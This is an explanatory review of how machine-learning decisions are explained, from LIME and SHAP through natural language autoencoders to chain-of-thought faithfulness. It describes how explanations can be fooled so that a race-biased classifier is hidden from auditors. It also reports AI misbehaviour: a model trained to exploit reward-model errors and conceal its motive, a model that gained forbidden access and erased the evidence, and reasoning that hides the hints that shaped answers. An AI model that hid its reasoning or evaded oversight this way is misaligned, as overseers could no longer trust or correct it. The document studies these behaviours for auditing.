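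Maps changed in both tests for plain gradients and for GradCAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. With integrated gradients, a bird remained recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had become random, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

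Later work narrowed these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, so the result depends partly on the pictures used. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that Deep SHAP's maps do change when the weights are randomized, as do those of the other methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified. A map that depends on the weights can still point to the wrong pixels.

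### When the methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. Krishna and colleagues therefore compared six methods on four datasets by those three criteria.

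Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs. For a model that sorts news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank in fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions. The methods agreed more on records of criminal defendants with risk scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. These records have only seven inputs, and the methods agreed fairly well on which five mattered most, partly because any two selections of five from seven share at least three. But for some defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders.

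The pairs of methods that agreed most and least were both tested on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS defendants and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. Participants often chose a method because its theory seemed better or its paper was newer, or because the explanation matched their intuition. The paper reports that 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve such conflicts. This figure comes from 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no answer and two would have measured faithfulness. That is too few for a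 reliable percentage, but the reliance on intuition is worrying. One participant noticed that an explanation which credited only age and race might be a sign of biased data, which someone who preferred the more sensible-looking explanation would have missed.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods answer different questions, but users cannot easily tell which part is harmless. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable degree of agreement. Users would see fewer conflicting explanations, but the training changes the model to suit the explanations, and two methods can agree and still both be wrong.

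### Hiding a bias from LIME and SHAP

Conflicts like these arise by accident, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) produced misleading explanations on purpose in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They exploited the way both methods query a model with altered copies of real cases, many of which are unrealistic. For example, combining one person's age with another's employment history can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

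One piece of software hides a classifier that decides by race alone. It adds a harmless classifier that uses an irrelevant input, and a detector that separates real records from altered copies. Real people get the biased decision, while queries that look artificial go to the harmless classifier. LIME and SHAP query the model with altered copies, so an auditor who runs either one sees an explanation of the harmless classifier.

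Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 COMPAS defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, where the bias was based on gender. LIME ranked the irrelevant input first in every test case for the defendants and communities. For the loan applicants, it ranked a harmless input, the loan rate as a share of income, first in 91% of cases. Against SHAP, the attack removed the sensitive attribute from the top rank in 84% of cases for defendants, 100% for communities and 85% for loan applicants. When the harmless classifier used two irrelevant inputs, the rate against SHAP fell to 67% for defendants and 71% for communities. Attributions that must add up to the full difference are harder to shift onto a single input. The classifier built to deceive SHAP also reproduced the intended biased decision in only 75% to 91% of test cases, compared with all of them for the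 one built to deceive LIME.

The attack's success depends on how accurate the detector is. LIME is very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, exceeds 0.8. SHAP starts to become vulnerable at about 0.45, but the effect grows more gradually. The attack could not work on the four-applicant loan example, because every combination of inputs there describes a real kind of applicant.

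In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results and tried a repair that multiplies each input's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combination resisted attacks with weaker detectors but deteriorated once the detector's F1 score passed roughly 0.75. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they never built an attack aimed at the combination, so they cannot yet compare it fairly with LIME or SHAP alone. Multiplication seems a poor choice anyway. In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, the attack on LIME changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0, which would make the product 0 whatever the SHAP value.

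An auditor who can see real decisions has a simpler defence, which is to compare results across groups, as with the mortgage rates.

### Impossibility results

Attributions can mislead even when everyone is honest. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns add up to the gap from the baseline. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each input gets the share it would get on its own.

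The theorem concerns questions about a model's behaviour near one case, such as whether a higher income would raise this applicant's score. Suppose a user answers by looking only at the attribution. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding it absent, each for the least favourable model. Then, whatever rule the user follows,

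specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it farther away until the attribution reaches any desired number. Two models can therefore give income the same attribution even though more income helps the applicant in one and hurts in the other. The result applies to neural networks, which are flexible enough to be changed this way, but not to linear models.

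In the loan example, a mild case, debt had an attribution of zero although reducing it would raise the score by 10 points. Bilodeau and colleagues found the same inference in published medical research, where researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measure of patients' survival.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about the least favourable model might not matter for ordinary ones. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and examined 20 cases per network. For each input, they asked whether raising or lowering it would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. They found the true answers by changing the input and measuring the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing on almost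 all the tasks. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method was much better than guessing on images.

Their remedy is to test the question directly by querying the model, many times if necessary. To find out whether an X-ray classifier responds to a ten-pixel watermark, a tester changes those pixels at random and watches the output. If the output cannot change too steeply, roughly 20,000 queries are enough to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that doesn't exist. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, which rules the method out for whole images. For the refused applicant, two queries are enough, one with a job and one with low debt.

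*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that attribution to groups can succeed under the same assumptions. For the loan applicant, a group attribution might give −20 for the job, −10 for debt and −15 for the two together, so nobody would expect to gain 17.5 points by paying down debt. The paper builds networks that learn such groups and attribute their own predictions to them, so its method does not help with a model already in use.

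LIME and SHAP remain standard despite all this. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated widely used methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. LIME got 2 for including only relevant inputs and 1 for resistance to manipulation. On the same two properties, SHAP got 5 (for exact values) and 4. DiCE, a counterfactual method, also got 5 and 4, but only 1 for stability, partly because its search starts from random points. These scores are judgements from the literature, which Sovrano and colleagues reached by revising initial estimates from ChatGPT. SHAP's scores look generous given how often Slack and colleagues got it to produce misleading explanations.

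### The case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin's proposal would avoid the problem by making readable models, such as short lists of rules or simple point scores, the default for high-stakes decisions. Her main argument, from a 2019 article, is that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, a lender could use it in place of the black box. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is sometimes wrong and the user cannot tell when. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10%.

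Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data give little support to the usual argument for complex models, which is that they are more accurate. Both they and Lundberg and Lee treat that premise as often true. On the COMPAS records, logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and a neural network were both 84% accurate. On the German credit records, logistic regression was 74% accurate, the neural network 70%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 75%. The German credit test set had 200 applicants, so the forest classified only about two more correctly than logistic regression did. The argument is much stronger for photographs and free text, because nobody has a readable formula that recognises a thousand kinds of object from pixels.

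Others have replied by questioning how much readability achieves. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at spotting errors. Slack and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that bias is hard to find even in a fully transparent model, as in the mortgage example. Both points are good reasons not to rely on readability alone, but they don't make a strong case for preferring a black box with attributions, because its users face the same difficulties and the attributions may also be wrong. For tabular decisions such as credit, Rudin's default seems right unless a developer can show a real loss of accuracy.

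The lender in the example could send applicants the table of four scores, which contains all the information in both the attributions and the counterfactual. The developers of a large language model have no comparable table to send.

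## Reading the internal state of a language model

Those developers do have the activations, one for each layer and each *token* (a word or piece of a word). Five methods are meant to turn these unlabelled numbers into something a person can read. The question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" helps to compare them. A model might reach the answer, Austin, by first identifying the state as Texas.

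| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who interprets it | Check by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One activation | A score for one property | The researcher who chose the property | Shift the activation along the probe's direction and watch the answer |
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | A short list of active dictionary entries | A person or a language model that labels the entries | Strengthen or suppress an entry |
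| Attribution graph | A whole prompt and its answer | A diagram of which entries influenced which | A trained researcher | Swap an entry and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | Any reader, though someone has to verify it | None built in |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A few short paragraphs | Any reader, with the same caution | Edit the text, convert it back into an activation and steer the model with the difference |

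### Linear probes

A *linear probe* tests an activation for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. To build a probe for Texas, the researcher collects activations from texts that concern Texas and from texts that don't, then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

is near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. The product *w* · *a* is a weighted sum like the loan formula, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For an invented activation of only two numbers, *a* = (2, 1), and a probe with *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −1, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and *p* is 0.73.

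Probes need very little computation, so developers can run them while a model is working. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes probes that detect when a model has settled on an answer but is still writing out its reasoning. Stopping the model at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

A high probe score means the information is present, but the model may not be using it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and they urge care about what such findings prove. A model could encode "Texas" and still produce "Austin" from a memorised association between Austin and the city named in the prompt. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher can subtract a multiple of *w* from the activation and let the model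 finish its answer. The subtraction lowers the probe's score by construction, so only a change in the model's answer is evidence that the model was using the information.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns its own dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

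*a* ≈ *â* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

A common form of training minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ |*fᵢ*|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises large weights *f*, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers call the dictionary entries *features*. With invented numbers, the read-out for the Dallas question might be 3.1 × feature 20,417 plus 1.4 × feature 733, plus a few other terms.

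The dictionary has to be large because a model apparently encodes more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards only reconstruction, so it would be just as successful if no feature meant anything to a person. Someone has to name the features afterwards.

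A language model usually writes a feature's label after reading the passages in which the feature is most active. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, show how this can fail. One feature's label described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the feature was activated mainly by the passages' informal French. Their system tests each label on twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve matched prompts that shouldn't, and then revises the label. It also flags features that have no single meaning, such as one that fitted "coding snippets and equations" about as well as medical research terms.

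A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. But up to four revised labels competed with one original, and if all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. The French example is therefore better evidence that testing helps.

Researchers can also strengthen or suppress a feature and see how the output changes, but this step is optional in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, which doesn't use the results to rank labels. A label that passes the other tests describes when a feature is active, but those tests don't establish how the feature affects the answer.

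### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* traces how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. Researchers first train a *replacement model*, which imitates the original but consists of readable features. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

The Dallas question comes from research published in 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers' graph for Claude Haiku 3.5 contained a feature for Texas that became active before the model produced "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard of explanation because the experiment could have refuted the graph. They also caution that the graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently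 inside from the original even when its outputs match. The researchers observed the swap's effect in the original model, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

Each graph also takes a lot of skilled work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement, says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs both produce complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret carefully.

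### Models that answer questions about activations

An *activation oracle* removes the need for that expertise. It is a language model that takes activations and a question, such as "Which state is this about?", and answers in words. Researchers train it on questions whose right answers they know from the text that produced the activations.

The drawback is that the oracle, itself a language model, can produce a plausible answer without reading anything from the activation. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an oracle had to predict whether a model was about to answer A or B. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On arithmetic problems, it made up numbers unrelated to the problem. A probe trained on activations from another of the post's experiments reached 0.77 at detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to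 hear), although the researchers tested it on its own training data, which inflates the score. The oracle did better at recovering neighbouring tokens in a model's written reasoning. For the previous token, its F1 score was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for a language model that saw the same tokens as text.

The wording of the question also affects an oracle's results. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewordings shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10%. A question can also lead an oracle to make up an explanation. When the researchers asked one why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it invented a rationale about memorable brand names.

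### How a natural language autoencoder works

The main subject of the same paper is a method that asks no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published it in May 2026. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) replaces the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary English. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study:

- The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. Software replaces the numbers that normally represent that token with the activation, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs.
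- The *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. A final learned transformation converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

If *h* is the original activation and *z* the verbalizer's text, training minimises the average squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction:

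*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. The reconstructor does not receive the original text, so the description must contain all the information needed to rebuild the activation.

Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

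FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing *h̄* every time. If that error is 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense when they received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read thousands of text snippets and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both halves of the NLA on these descriptions. This brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its warm-start style.

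The warm start and the penalty keep the output readable, because any code that the reconstructor could decode would give a low loss. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. To check the finished NLAs for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their paragraphs. The FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. But the descriptions sound like an account of a model's thoughts because Opus wrote the warm-start examples that way, so their plausibility is weak evidence that they are faithful.

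### From rabbit to mouse, and other cases

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference Δ between the two results to the model's activation at that one token:

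*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

A vector built from the word "mouse" may simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment is harder to explain this way. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus almost always gave an even one. Editing the description to say that even numbers would be penalised made odd answers much more common, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers. The setup is fragile, however, and the original behaviour did not appear when the researchers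 tried it through Anthropic's public interface.

The most useful case involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five transcripts in five languages, the descriptions named the eventual language well before the model switched to it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the training data included prompts someone had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language, and they found such data when they searched for it.

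The NLA suggested that faulty data caused the behaviour, and the search confirmed it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether the NLA was needed to suggest this cause. They described the behaviour to two Claude models whose training data predated the NLA paper and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. Claude Opus 4.1 put the faulty data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three. In each of the four case studies they tried from the NLA paper, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have helped the models. Still, the result suggests that investigators of these cases needed a way to choose between guesses more than a way to produce them.

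### The auditing results

Anthropic also tested NLAs in a game with a known answer. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit errors in *reward models*, the software that scores a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 such errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal why. An auditing agent, itself a language model, won if it identified the single motive behind the model's odd habits.

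Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setting. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA descriptions sometimes mentioned that idea or even the Oxford study.

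This advantage over sparse autoencoders is real but small. Even with an NLA, the agents failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the layer, as an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the altered model itself, so the verbalizer had the fictitious study in its own weights. An auditor could do the same with a real model, but this makes it harder to tell what came from the activation and what the verbalizer already contained. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing.

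Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that NLAs can also reveal planted secrets. They used models that others had trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's, and gave the difference to the original model's NLA. For most of the models, the NLA's text contained the secret word. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the altered model did not have to write anything. On the harder task of detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad advice, NLAs did better than a method that uses only outputs but worse than the best methods for comparing models.

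### Confabulation

NLA descriptions contain mistakes, which a reader soon finds by comparing them with the original text. For the couplet, the NLA reported the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Researchers call this *confabulation*, a specific false claim that reads like an observation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined these errors by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text. The false claims were usually related to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad claims about the subject were right more often than names or quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the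 difference was too noisy to judge individual claims by. The paper's advice to readers amounts to four rules:

- Read for recurring themes, and distrust names, numbers and quotations.
- Give more weight to a claim that appears at several tokens.
- Check every claim about the prompt against the prompt.
- Confirm a claim about the model's reasoning by another method before relying on it.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Some of the unsupported claims may be reasonable predictions of what comes next, so these figures probably overstate how much is plainly false. The descriptions were still informative,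 since a language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

One of their examples shows how a description can be both false and informative. The source text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly indicated that the text was about to give someone's real name, but its description gave the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of the invented surnames look like the real one. Such a resemblance can help the reconstructor find the right region even though the wrong name misinforms the reader.

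The two groups got different results on whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as they trained their Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. Both findings may be correct, because the groups used different models and judges. Neither is a reason to expect a higher FVE to make individual claims more reliable.

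Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no extra reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy suggests north or east, the description "east or west" leaves only east, so the verbalizer is rewarded. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in information while limiting the growth of confabulation. It still rewards descriptions for helping to recover the activation, so it can reward a false description that helps.

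A more direct remedy is to reward accurate claims during training and penalise false ones. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a language model as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the NLA learned to be vague. For example, it came to describe a notice from a Korean language programme only as an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Using the judge only in a short final phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness. But the judge ignored claims it could not check, including any about the inner state of the model being described, so the remedy has no direct effect on the claims an auditor cares about most.

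### Whether describing an activation explains an output

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would leave those claims untested. In their example, a description lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the word list alone. The interpretation could be true, false or missing, and the score would change only to the extent that its wording affected the reconstruction. In their terms, the list *identifies* the state and the interpretation *characterises* what it does. Similarly, "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, but only the second phrase hints at how the model got to Austin.

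The argument is sound as a criticism of the score. It is weaker against the case studies, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed each one with a separate method. The difficulty is greatest where there is no conclusive check. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. (The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any description indicated a test, so the percentages do not measure the strength of a belief.) Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, and pushing the activations towards or away from "this is a test" raised or lowered it as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which registered only a benchmark's formatting would behave the same way.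 The experiments show that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether read-outs help to predict what a model would do if its prompt were different. In one of their cases, the open model Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code, saying that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9 when the true range is 2 to 11. The mistake was caused by the misleading names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min". Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after an agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

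They collected 1,294 claims of this sort about Gemma, some true and some false. Claude Opus 4.8 had to judge whether each edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with the help of an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. Across all settings, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was the same with a second target model and with predictors from other companies. The paper's four authors were testing their own tools, since three of them also worked on the NLA paper and the fourth led the work on activation oracles.

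The outputs suggest why. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Planted secrets are easier to find because they appear as content that isn't in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt already, but its connection to the output is missing.

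Bazzani and Mossing similarly found that NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B were better at bringing out information than at identifying causes. Qwen3-8B predicted a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essayist's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either from the text alone, so using a stronger model would be simpler for these questions. To test whether NLAs could identify causes, the researchers used multiple-choice questions in which a misleading mark pointed to a wrong answer, and checked whether the descriptions revealed if the mark had caused the model's mistake. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the method raised it substantially. Some abilities declined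 with longer training, including describing how the model had solved a mathematics problem.

On this evidence, describing an activation doesn't explain an output. In the loan example, it is like telling the applicant that the model has registered a debt ratio of 45, without mentioning the weight of −0.8 that makes the ratio count against them. A read-out can show what information is present at one layer and one token, and sometimes that is enough to suggest an explanation. To establish the explanation, researchers have to intervene, for example by swapping Texas for California or renaming the inputs of a function. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions from their comparison because changing the prompt would reveal the answer, so their result is not evidence against attribution graphs or against NLAs whose descriptions someone has edited and tested.

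### Who uses these read-outs

Researchers and auditors use NLAs, mostly inside the companies that build the models. Bazzani and Mossing write that NLAs are commonly used in audits before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader mentioned in neither the prompt nor the model's output. An early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained access rights it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

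Outsiders can try the method on open models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public demonstration on Neuronpedia and an interface for researchers that allows 120 requests an hour by default, each covering up to 16 tokens. They warn about confabulation, and report that an NLA can sometimes write passable labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder, though they don't know why. Nobody outside Anthropic can use the method on a Claude model, because it needs the model's activations, which Anthropic does not release.

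The computation NLAs require is another obstacle to wider use. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors after the warm start. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Probes need little enough computation for routine use, but each one detects a single property.

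Apart from experimental dashboards that show people a few internal scores, none of this work shows read-outs to end users, and none of it describes a lender or hospital sending one to an affected person. That is probably for the best at present, because a refused applicant would receive a fluent paragraph and have no way to tell which parts were observed and which were invented. An auditor can check a description by comparing it with the prompt, looking at neighbouring tokens and running an experiment.

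## Explanations that a language model gives of itself

When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, it answered 95. Asked how it got there, it described adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, as taught in schools. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that attribution graphs instead showed two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum at around 92. The other used a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95.

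The model's explanation isn't entirely wrong, since both methods treat the last digits separately, but the graphs showed no carrying. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without any such text to copy. Nothing in its training forced its explanations to match its methods. The explanation is highly plausible, because anyone who checks it will find that it gives the right sum, but it is mostly unfaithful.

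### Reasoning before the answer, summaries and later justifications

Most users of chat assistants get their explanations in this form, as text that a model writes about itself. How closely the text is tied to the answer depends on when the model writes it and who does the writing:

- A *chain of thought* is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The model computes each new token from everything before it, including its own steps, so the chain can influence the answer. But the question is still there too, and the model can answer straight from that.
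- A *reasoning summary* is a shorter version of the chain, usually written by a model as well. The answer doesn't depend on it at all. It inherits any faults in the chain, and the summariser can leave things out or add its own.
- A *justification* is what a user gets by asking "Why?" afterwards, as in the addition example. It cannot have helped to produce an answer that already existed. The model can still draw on the activations it computed earlier, but it can also write whatever reasons people usually give.

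*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how information gets from a prompt *P* to an answer *A*. In faithful reasoning, the information that matters passes through the chain of thought *C* (*P* → *C* → *A*). In unfaithful reasoning, some of it bypasses the chain (*P* → *A*). The chain is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer, *sufficient* if it determines the answer, and *complete* if it contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Suppose a language model assesses the refused loan applicant. If the chain discusses only the debt ratio, but the model would have approved the same person at a different address, information about the address bypassed the chain.

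Not all users can read a reasoning model's full chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it withheld the raw chain and displayed a model-written summary. Anthropic and Google also adopted summaries in 2025. People who run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read the whole chain. The main experiments on faithfulness tested chains and final answers, so their results may not apply to summaries.

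### Planting a hint and looking for it in the explanation

Researchers seldom know what caused a model's answer, so they often test its explanations by introducing a cause themselves. They add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the hint's influence.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version of the experiment, the prompt contained worked examples whose correct option always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

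Earlier tests used models that wrote out their reasoning on request. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025, used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

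Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, for example by attributing it to a Stanford professor or by telling the model that it had given this answer in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

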